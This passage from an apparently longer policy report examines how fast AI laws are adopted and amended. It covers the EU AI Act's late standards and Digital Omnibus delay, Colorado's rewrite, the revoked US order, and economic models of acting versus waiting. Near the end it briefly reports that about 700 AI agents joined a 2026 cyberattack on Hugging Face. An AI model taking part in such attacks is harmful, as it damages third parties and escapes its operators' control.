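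The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, about 41 months after the original request. That is longer than the EU took to adopt the AI Act after proposing it. The other standards were still in development then. The first one came two months after most high-risk rules were originally due to apply, but the EU had already postponed those rules, partly because the standards were missing.

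The early request probably contributed to the delay. Asking for standards before the law was final gave the bodies an extra year, but in May 2023 Parliament had not adopted its position and the requirements were still unsettled. Waiting for the final text would have left less than a year until the first deadline. Either way, the timetable depended on experts from many companies and countries agreeing on detailed methods for a field with little established practice.

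Companies can show that they meet the law's requirements without using harmonised standards. A large company with its own lawyers and engineers may be able to manage this. A small one has more reason to wait for the standards, because it would have to pay for the work of choosing its own method and risk a regulator later disagreeing with it.

General-purpose models also lack standards, but the EU's code of practice partly fills the gap. It gave companies usable guidance before the duties applied, but unlike following a harmonised standard, signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

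So far the missing standards have done more damage than the old threshold. A threshold that is too low gives some companies unnecessary duties and officials more companies to oversee, but the rules still apply to the most powerful models. Because the standards were not ready, the EU postponed most of its protections against harmful uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit.

### Predictability and democratic control

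Companies reasonably object to thresholds that change often. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the computing infrastructure for a large model three to twelve months before training it, then train it for two to six months. A project can therefore last up to 18 months, and a threshold reviewed twice a year could change three times in that period. Developers might also delay a training run until after a review, or disclose information selectively to influence the result.

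The objection applies mostly to lowering a threshold, which can impose new duties on a company halfway through a project. Raising a threshold removes duties, so it requires much less notice. An increase can still be unfair to a company that has already paid for compliance while its competitors waited, but that is a weaker reason to keep an outdated number. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding expected ranges for future thresholds, which would give developers some warning of changes in either direction.

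The stronger objection to frequent changes is democratic. A new threshold, even if it looks like a technical correction, decides which companies have to test their models and report serious incidents. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would end the presumption of systemic risk for 23 of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have a compute estimate, and Parliament and the Council could only accept or reject the change.

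Legislators still have a fair amount of control. They chose to delegate the number and stated what it should reflect, and either institution can block a change. Voting on a full amendment to the law every year would give them more say over the details, but they would have to reopen a negotiated text each time, and other disputes could easily delay the new number.

Parliament and the Council have much less control when the Commission does nothing, because they can only object to a delegated act once it exists. They can take the power away, but that would make the threshold harder to change. They can also amend the law themselves, but delegation was meant to make that unnecessary. The words "when necessary" also make it hard to prove that the Commission has missed a deadline. Legislators could fix this by requiring the Commission to publish a decision on the threshold every six or twelve months,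 with reasons, even if it decides to change nothing.

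## How quickly can an AI law be amended once it has fallen behind?

Amending a law ordinarily requires sending it back to the legislature, a step that delegated powers were meant to make unnecessary. The EU amended its AI Act in eight months, about a fifth of the time it took to pass the original. Colorado took two years to replace its AI law, and a US president revoked an executive order on AI in a day. Most of these changes had little to do with advances in AI.

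### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 (an "omnibus" is an EU law that changes several others at once). The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and the European Parliament on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council did so on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

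| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal until Parliament and Council both had positions | Almost 26 months | 4 months |
| Negotiations between them | Less than 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Political agreement to adoption | 5 months | Under 8 weeks |
| Adoption to entry into force | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 39 months | 8 months |

The EU took 37 months to write the original law and 7 months to write the amendment, counting only to adoption. AI time horizons doubled 5.6 times while it wrote the original, at the slower long-run rate, and about twice while it wrote the amendment, at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.2 months.

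The amendment was a smaller job than the AI Act. It fills 41 pages of the Official Journal, compared with 144 for the Act, and legislators had already negotiated the text they were editing. The eight months also exclude the time the Commission took to act. The standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025, and the law changed about 15 months after that warning.

### What the amendment postponed

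| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

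The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI kept the existing dates for the rules on general-purpose models and for most duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment's official text, attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and do not mention changes in AI as a reason. The delay leaves the high-risk rules further behind the technology, because legislators mostly wrote them between 2021 and 2024 and the first will now apply 79 months after the proposal. During the 16-month delay, AI time horizons would double nearly four times at the recent rate.

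The postponement may leave some people waiting much longer than 16 months for protection. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt from the rules unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The European Union extended this exemption to new units of the same model, so a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

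### What it updated

The clearest update is a pair of bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company breaks a ban if it offers a system for that purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. A user breaks a ban only by using a system to make the material. Under the recitals, whether safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art, so companies may have to do more as filtering improves.

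The Commission's proposal did not include these bans, judging by the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament. Legislators added them after the Grok scandal. The law was changed about seven months after the scandal broke, and the bans applied about four months after that. The Commission reported the same gap in its scheduled review on 20 May, 13 days after negotiators struck their deal.

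Seven months makes the response look faster than it was, though. DeepNude, an app that used AI to undress women in photographs, appeared in 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Better models made the abuse easier and far more common, but legislators could have seen the problem coming.

Other parts of the Omnibus lightened duties. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support such knowledge. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent safeguards into machinery law by delegated act, to apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), call the wait a "two-year limbo" and imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and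 leaves no record of why. Machinery would have had no high-risk rules until August 2027 anyway, so the added delay is one year, or longer if the Commission is late.

### How the deadline sped things up

If legislators had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August 2026 without most of their standards, and in some countries without an authority to enforce them. The deadline put pressure on people who wanted to avoid the rules, whereas a sunset clause puts pressure on people who want to keep a law. Those who wanted to avoid the rules included most governments and much of industry, and they had enough votes to amend the law.

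EU legislators finished the amendment six days before the deadline. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, after the deadline, so legislators shortened the wait to three days. The margin was small partly because negotiators had failed to agree in late April on the rules for regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The Commission could have avoided the rush. On the day of the proposal, Caroli (2025), who had worked on the original Act for Parliament, pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that a separate amendment changing only the dates could have passed in a couple of months. Earlier in 2025, the EU had used such an amendment to postpone its corporate sustainability rules, passing it 47 days after the Commission proposed the delay. Parliament took almost nine months to reach a position on the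 rest of that package.

Splitting the AI package would have given legislators more time to examine its substance. But only the part on dates would still have had a deadline, so the new bans might well have taken longer.

The rush limited scrutiny. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". Two political groups tabled 14 more amendments before the final vote in Parliament, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). Members could vote on these only after passing a procedural motion, and they adopted none of the amendments.

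### Did the EU only buy time?

The Commission argued that late standards and missing authorities had made the law more expensive to follow than planned. It estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to Niestadt. More than half of that would come from dropping the duty to train staff, and €68 million to €204 million from the new high-risk dates. The real saving is probably smaller, because the final law kept a weaker training duty. The estimate also leaves out harm to people whom the high-risk rules would have protected.

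In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU gave everyone "more time to remain uncertain". Raposo thinks the new bans close a real gap, but sees the Act's main faults as design faults that changing the dates does not fix. One set of standards has to serve fields as different as health care and policing, and few organisations are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once.

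AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several campaign groups, objects to reopening the law at all before its main safeguards applied. The groups worry that companies will learn to treat the years between adoption and application as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. They also criticise legislators for adding bans at the last minute when the Act already had a review process for them. The second criticism is weaker, because the review can only identify a gap, and legislators would still have had to amend the Act to close it.

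The postponement can still help if standards bodies and governments use the time. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 14 months before the new date for Annex III. Caroli considers the national authorities more important because they are needed to enforce the rules, whereas companies can comply without standards.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start soon after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Caroli warned that this would give companies a reason to delay the standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which removes that incentive. But if the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or pass another postponement.

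### Colorado's two-year repair

Colorado passed its AI law in five weeks, then debated it for two years. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it applied, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

| Date | Event | Start date afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor signs SB 24-205 | 1 February 2026 |
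| Spring 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on changes | 1 February 2026 |
| August 2025 | A special session agrees only on a new date | 30 June 2026 |
| April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Governor signs a replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |

A working group of legislators and state officials, including some from the governor's and attorney general's offices, tried to break the deadlock after the special session. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging Colorado's AI law in court, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that many technology companies said the law would drive businesses out of the state.

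The replacement law requires much less of companies. It drops their duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The original law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, and the new one covers AI that "materially influences" them. Neither wording depends on a particular generation of AI. Legislators rewrote the law because they disagreed about how much to demand of companies, and they would have disagreed even if AI had not changed since 2024.

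The EU took 37 months to adopt its AI Act and 7 months to amend it, while Colorado adopted its law in one month and replaced it 24 months later. Much of the negotiation that Colorado skipped in 2024 seems to have taken place after adoption, while companies were preparing for the original law, which never took effect.

### The revoked US executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies many tasks with deadlines and required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's other decisions.

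The 2024 Republican platform said that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The order's critics did not argue that it was out of date. Its reporting threshold was still well above most models in January 2025, so in technical terms it was less outdated than the EU's threshold.

Trump revoked Biden's order with one signature, but setting a new policy took longer. Three days after the revocation, he ordered officials to look for earlier actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. The AI Action Plan followed six months later and did not restore the reporting duty. An executive order is the quickest of these instruments to update, but Trump revoked Biden's instead of updating it.

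### Technology, readiness or politics

One way to classify these changes is by whether governments would have made them even if AI had stopped improving the day they adopted the original text.

| Change | Main reason | Likely without further progress in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk rules | Readiness | Yes |
| EU bans AI that makes non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Technology | Probably not so soon |
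| EU lightens duties on staff training and machinery | Politics | Yes |
| Colorado postpones its law | Politics | Yes |
| Colorado replaces its law | Politics | Yes |
| US revokes Executive Order 14110 | Politics | Yes |

Only one of the six changes updated a law for new technology. The labels are slightly simplified, because supporters of lighter duties also cited compliance costs, and fear of losing the AI race gives a government another reason to deregulate. Still, counting amendments would greatly overstate how often governments bring AI law up to date.

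### Was amendment faster than the built-in devices?

The EU took eight months to amend its AI Act through the ordinary legislative process, setting new dates and adding two bans. The Act's first yearly review came late and led to no direct change in the law, and the Commission has not used its power to raise the compute threshold.

In the United States, Utah's legislators revised their AI law less than a year after it took effect, in the session before it was due to expire. Colorado's legislators took two years to revise theirs, which had no expiry date. Utah's law was much narrower, however, so the expiry date may explain little of the difference in speed.

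The EU and Colorado both passed their amendments shortly before disputed rules were due to apply, and both mainly delayed or reduced duties. Their speed is weak evidence that legislators could tighten a law as quickly if it were already in force and no deadline were approaching. For example, Parliament and the Council could have corrected the compute threshold in the Omnibus but did not. The new bans did add duties quickly, but they had strong public support and were part of a law that legislators already had to finish by August.

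## Should governments draft faster, wait, or write rules that age slowly?

Governments rarely amend AI laws in response to advances in AI, so the timing and wording of the first version matter a lot. They can legislate sooner, wait until they know more, or avoid wording that depends on today's technology. Acting early makes most sense when the harm can't be undone, and waiting when a use spreads slowly and is easy to reverse. Technology-neutral wording helps a definition last, but the duties attached to it can still go out of date.

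### Legislating sooner

A year saved at the start brings forward everything that depends on the law, including its standards, its authorities and the day its rules apply. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to measure the benefit with a simulation. It compares two curves that rise from 0 to 1, one for the spread of AI (S) and one for how far institutions have caught up (I). The "social burden" H is the area where S is above I:

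H = ∫ max(S(t) − I(t), 0) dt

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.394/D)(t − L − D/2)))

Here, t is the number of years since ChatGPT's release, L is the wait until the rules start to take effect, and D is the time their coverage takes to grow from 10% to 90%. The 1.386 comes from assuming that AI's impact on society grows as fast as training compute, which doubles every six months. Kim set L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force, and D at two years, the time the Act originally allowed before most of its rules applied.

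| Scenario | L | D | Burden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 1.67 years | 2 years | 1.51 | – |
| Law starts a year sooner | 0.67 years | 2 years | 0.54 | 64.2% |
| Rollout takes half as long | 1.67 years | 1 year | 1.05 | 30.3% |

A burden of 1 equals one year in which AI has spread everywhere and no rules cover it.

The two-to-one advantage of starting sooner follows from the formula. Coverage reaches 50% at L + D/2, so taking a year off L brings that point forward by a year, while taking a year off D brings it forward by six months. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that AI is halfway through its spread after one year, and Kim gives no evidence for this. If AI took two years to get halfway, the same formula would give reductions of about 95% and 40%. Kim accepts that no historical data supports the model and presents the figures as an illustration of a trend.

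A bigger problem is that the simulation cannot show that a law came too early, because its formula counts only the time when AI is ahead of the rules. The formula also gives a badly designed law the same score as a good one. An AI Act adopted a year earlier would score as a 64% improvement, even if it had lacked most of its duties for the makers of foundation models.

Kim recommends starting with guidelines or other non-binding rules instead of waiting for a perfect law. This partly avoids the problem, because officials can replace a guideline much more easily than a statute. But companies can ignore voluntary guidance, so it is least useful against those most likely to cause harm.

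### What waiting is worth

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait before legislating. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company with a real option can make an investment later but doesn't have to, and that flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain. A legislature that has not yet passed a rule is in a similar position.

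Suppose a rule against some AI practice would bring a benefit of 100 if the practice is harmful and a net loss of 60 if it is harmless, and the two are equally likely. Waiting a year would show which is true but reduce the benefit by 20.

act now = (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 60) = 20

wait a year = 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40

Waiting is worth twice as much because legislators never pass the useless rule. More generally, it is the better choice if

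p × loss from delay < (1 − p) × cost of a mistaken rule

where p is the chance that the practice is harmful. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, makes a related point about two slogans that usually appear on opposite sides of this debate. In their weaker forms the two principles are compatible, because both ask regulators to take full account of the cost of wrong decisions.

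The example assumes that legislators can act once they know the answer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier research warning that delaying a decision is a real option only with a credible right to act later. If the legislature has only a 50% chance of passing the rule next year, waiting is worth 20, no more than acting now. This is a serious problem in the US Congress, where hardly any AI bills become law.

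Rinehart argues that American regulators already have plenty of tools, including consumer protection law, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. This argument is convincing for familiar harms such as fraud, where a new statute may add little. It is less convincing for dangers that call for testing before release, because recalls and lawsuits mostly start after something has gone wrong.

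Waiting is also only useful if governments learn something in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* distinguishes companies that only wait from those that run a limited pilot, which takes resources but teaches them how the technology works in their own organisation. Governments can run pilots too, as Utah did before it passed its law on mental health chatbots.

### When harm cannot be undone

Waiting is much less attractive if schools, employers or hospitals reorganise around a practice in the meantime. If a year's delay used up 70 of the 100 in the example, waiting would be worth 15, which is less than acting at once would be worth.

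Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, put this risk at the centre of an economic model. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves quickly but may prove harmful. A sector should switch only if

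gain in output today > μ × λ × η × long-run loss if the sector is stuck

where μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which the danger would show itself, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and any gain today would justify adoption. The possible loss grows with the technology's capability, since a more powerful tool does more damage in the wrong hands. So if potential damage is large, faster progress eventually calls for slower adoption.

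Rinehart, Acemoglu and Lensman all see value in waiting, but they disagree about what to delay. Rinehart would delay legislation while AI spreads, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can be better to delay the use of AI in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm while society learns about the risk.

Their result assumes that the danger becomes clearer over time even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using it. Suppose that AI brings a benefit (b) of 1 in each of two periods, causes damage (d) of 3 in each if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first (δ = 0.9). Full adoption is then the best choice as long as the chance of harm is below these limits:

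if society can reverse it: (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 3.9 = 49%

if it cannot: b / ((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1 / 4.8 = 21%

(Gans' draft prints a minus sign in the first denominator, but the derivation gives a plus.) Without any learning, the limit would be 33%. The chance to learn therefore justifies more risk if society can reverse course, but the limit falls below 33% if it cannot. Rinehart's advice fits reversible cases, such as a shopping assistant that a company can switch off. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

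In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They prove that the best policy in the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. This holds however the company learns, and even if it ignores some of the harm to others. The adaptive limit is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later. Revising the cap is the difficult part in practice. The regulator in the model can revise it every period, but the European Commission appears not to have changed the AI Act's compute threshold at all.

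The choice between acting and waiting also depends on whether knowledge grows faster than harm. In a climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points are close. With AI, there is the added problem that evidence about one generation of models may not apply to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should pause for safety research. Postponing the pause is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have lost their value. Even then, the gain has to outweigh the danger of leaving earlier models less protected.

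### Rules that do not name a technology

A third approach is to write rules that don't name a technology and instead regulate what a system does, what results it must achieve, or what duties the people behind it have. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) examines this approach for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in flexible rules, were among the members that supported or advised the project.

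Technological neutrality has three meanings in the paper. Laws should apply equally to technologies that do the same job, should survive technical change, and should not steer innovation towards particular solutions. The second meaning, surviving technical change, matters most for keeping policy current. Legislatures lack the time to revise a law every six months, a period that Meyers and colleagues call "an eternity" at AI's current pace.

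An EU telecoms directive from 2002 shows how technology-neutral wording can succeed or fail. It defined a communications network by its function, carrying signals, and that definition has covered many technologies invented since. Its definition of a communications service, as one that consists mainly of carrying signals, sounded equally neutral but, according to Meyers and colleagues, left out internet calling services that did the same job as a telephone. The EU later widened the service definition, so it needed the temporary exemption for scanning private messages.

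Article 3(1) of the AI Act shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of technology-neutral rules. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition covers systems that follow logical rules, learn from labelled examples or learn by trial and error, so a system remains covered if its developers switch between these methods. It also covers chatbots and agents without naming either.

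The drawback is that a company cannot always tell whether the law applies to it. A bank with an old statistical program for scoring loans has to decide whether the program "infers" or only calculates. The Commission's original proposal had an annex listing techniques, including statistical ones, which would have given the bank a clearer answer but needed updating as methods changed. The Commission has since issued guidelines on the final definition. Meyers and colleagues note that these guidelines are less neutral than the Act but easier to revise. Leaving the detail to guidelines seems sensible if the Commission does revise them.

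Uncertainty is also harder on small companies, because they have fewer lawyers to interpret general wording. This is partly why neutral laws tend to end up with specific numbers. For example, companies asked for a clear test of which models count as general-purpose, and the Commission responded with another compute threshold.

Even a neutral definition can't keep a law current if the law's duties rest on old assumptions. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, which works well when there is a right answer to compare the output with, but there isn't one when an AI agent negotiates a contract. The agent may also move between high-risk and ordinary uses from one task to the next. The company that deploys it controls much of the risk, but the Act places most duties on the company that supplies it. Meyers and colleagues therefore want rules that are also neutral about who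 does what in the supply chain and that make every company responsible for passing on the information others need to deal with an incident.

Naming a technology was sometimes the better choice, as with the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* goes further and calls the search for lasting rules "structurally inadequate" for AI. It recommends modular rules that change in response to several kinds of warning sign. *LLMs meet the AI Act* raises the opposite concern, that legislators will revise the law too often. The AI Act's record so far suggests too little revision is the more immediate problem.

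### Capability or adoption?

All three approaches need a measure of how fast AI is changing the world outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society depends more on how fast people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes a similar case and describes adoption lagging decades behind innovation in safety-critical fields.

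Canada aims to raise business use of AI from about 12% in mid-2025 to 60% by 2034. To meet that target, use would have to double roughly every four years, compared with every 4.2 months for METR's time horizons. The EU spent 37 months on the AI Act, which is less than one doubling at Canada's target rate.

Slower adoption would also change Kim's results. If AI's impact doubles every two years at first and reaches the halfway point after five years, the AI Act's burden falls from 1.51 to 0.32 without any change to the law. Kim found a smaller reduction from legislating a year sooner, so the assumed pace of adoption affects the burden more than that year does.

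But adoption can be fast. ChatGPT spread quickly because people could sign up without permission from an employer or a regulator. Some risks also hardly depend on adoption.

| Risk | What has to happen before harm spreads | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring or lending | Many employers or banks adopt AI | Years |
| Harmful advice from chatbots | Many people start using a product | Months |
| Cyberattack | One group obtains a capable model and uses it, or loses control of it | As fast as capability grows |

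Cyberattacks are the clearest case. According to METR's investigation, about 700 OpenAI agents, all run by a single company, joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names the attack as one of two events that led to a month in which safety concerns dominated the AI policy debate. Sinha is sceptical of that debate and thinks talk of rogue superintelligence misdirects the law, but the attack was real and did not require superintelligence.

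Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on making models safe or restricting access to them. For cyberattacks, that means repairing software faster and preparing organisations to recover. This work depends on how quickly organisations act. When they are slow to adopt AI, governments have more time to write rules for its use in hiring or lending. But slow repairs make cyberattacks more dangerous, because an attacker needs only one capable model while thousands of companies have to fix their systems.
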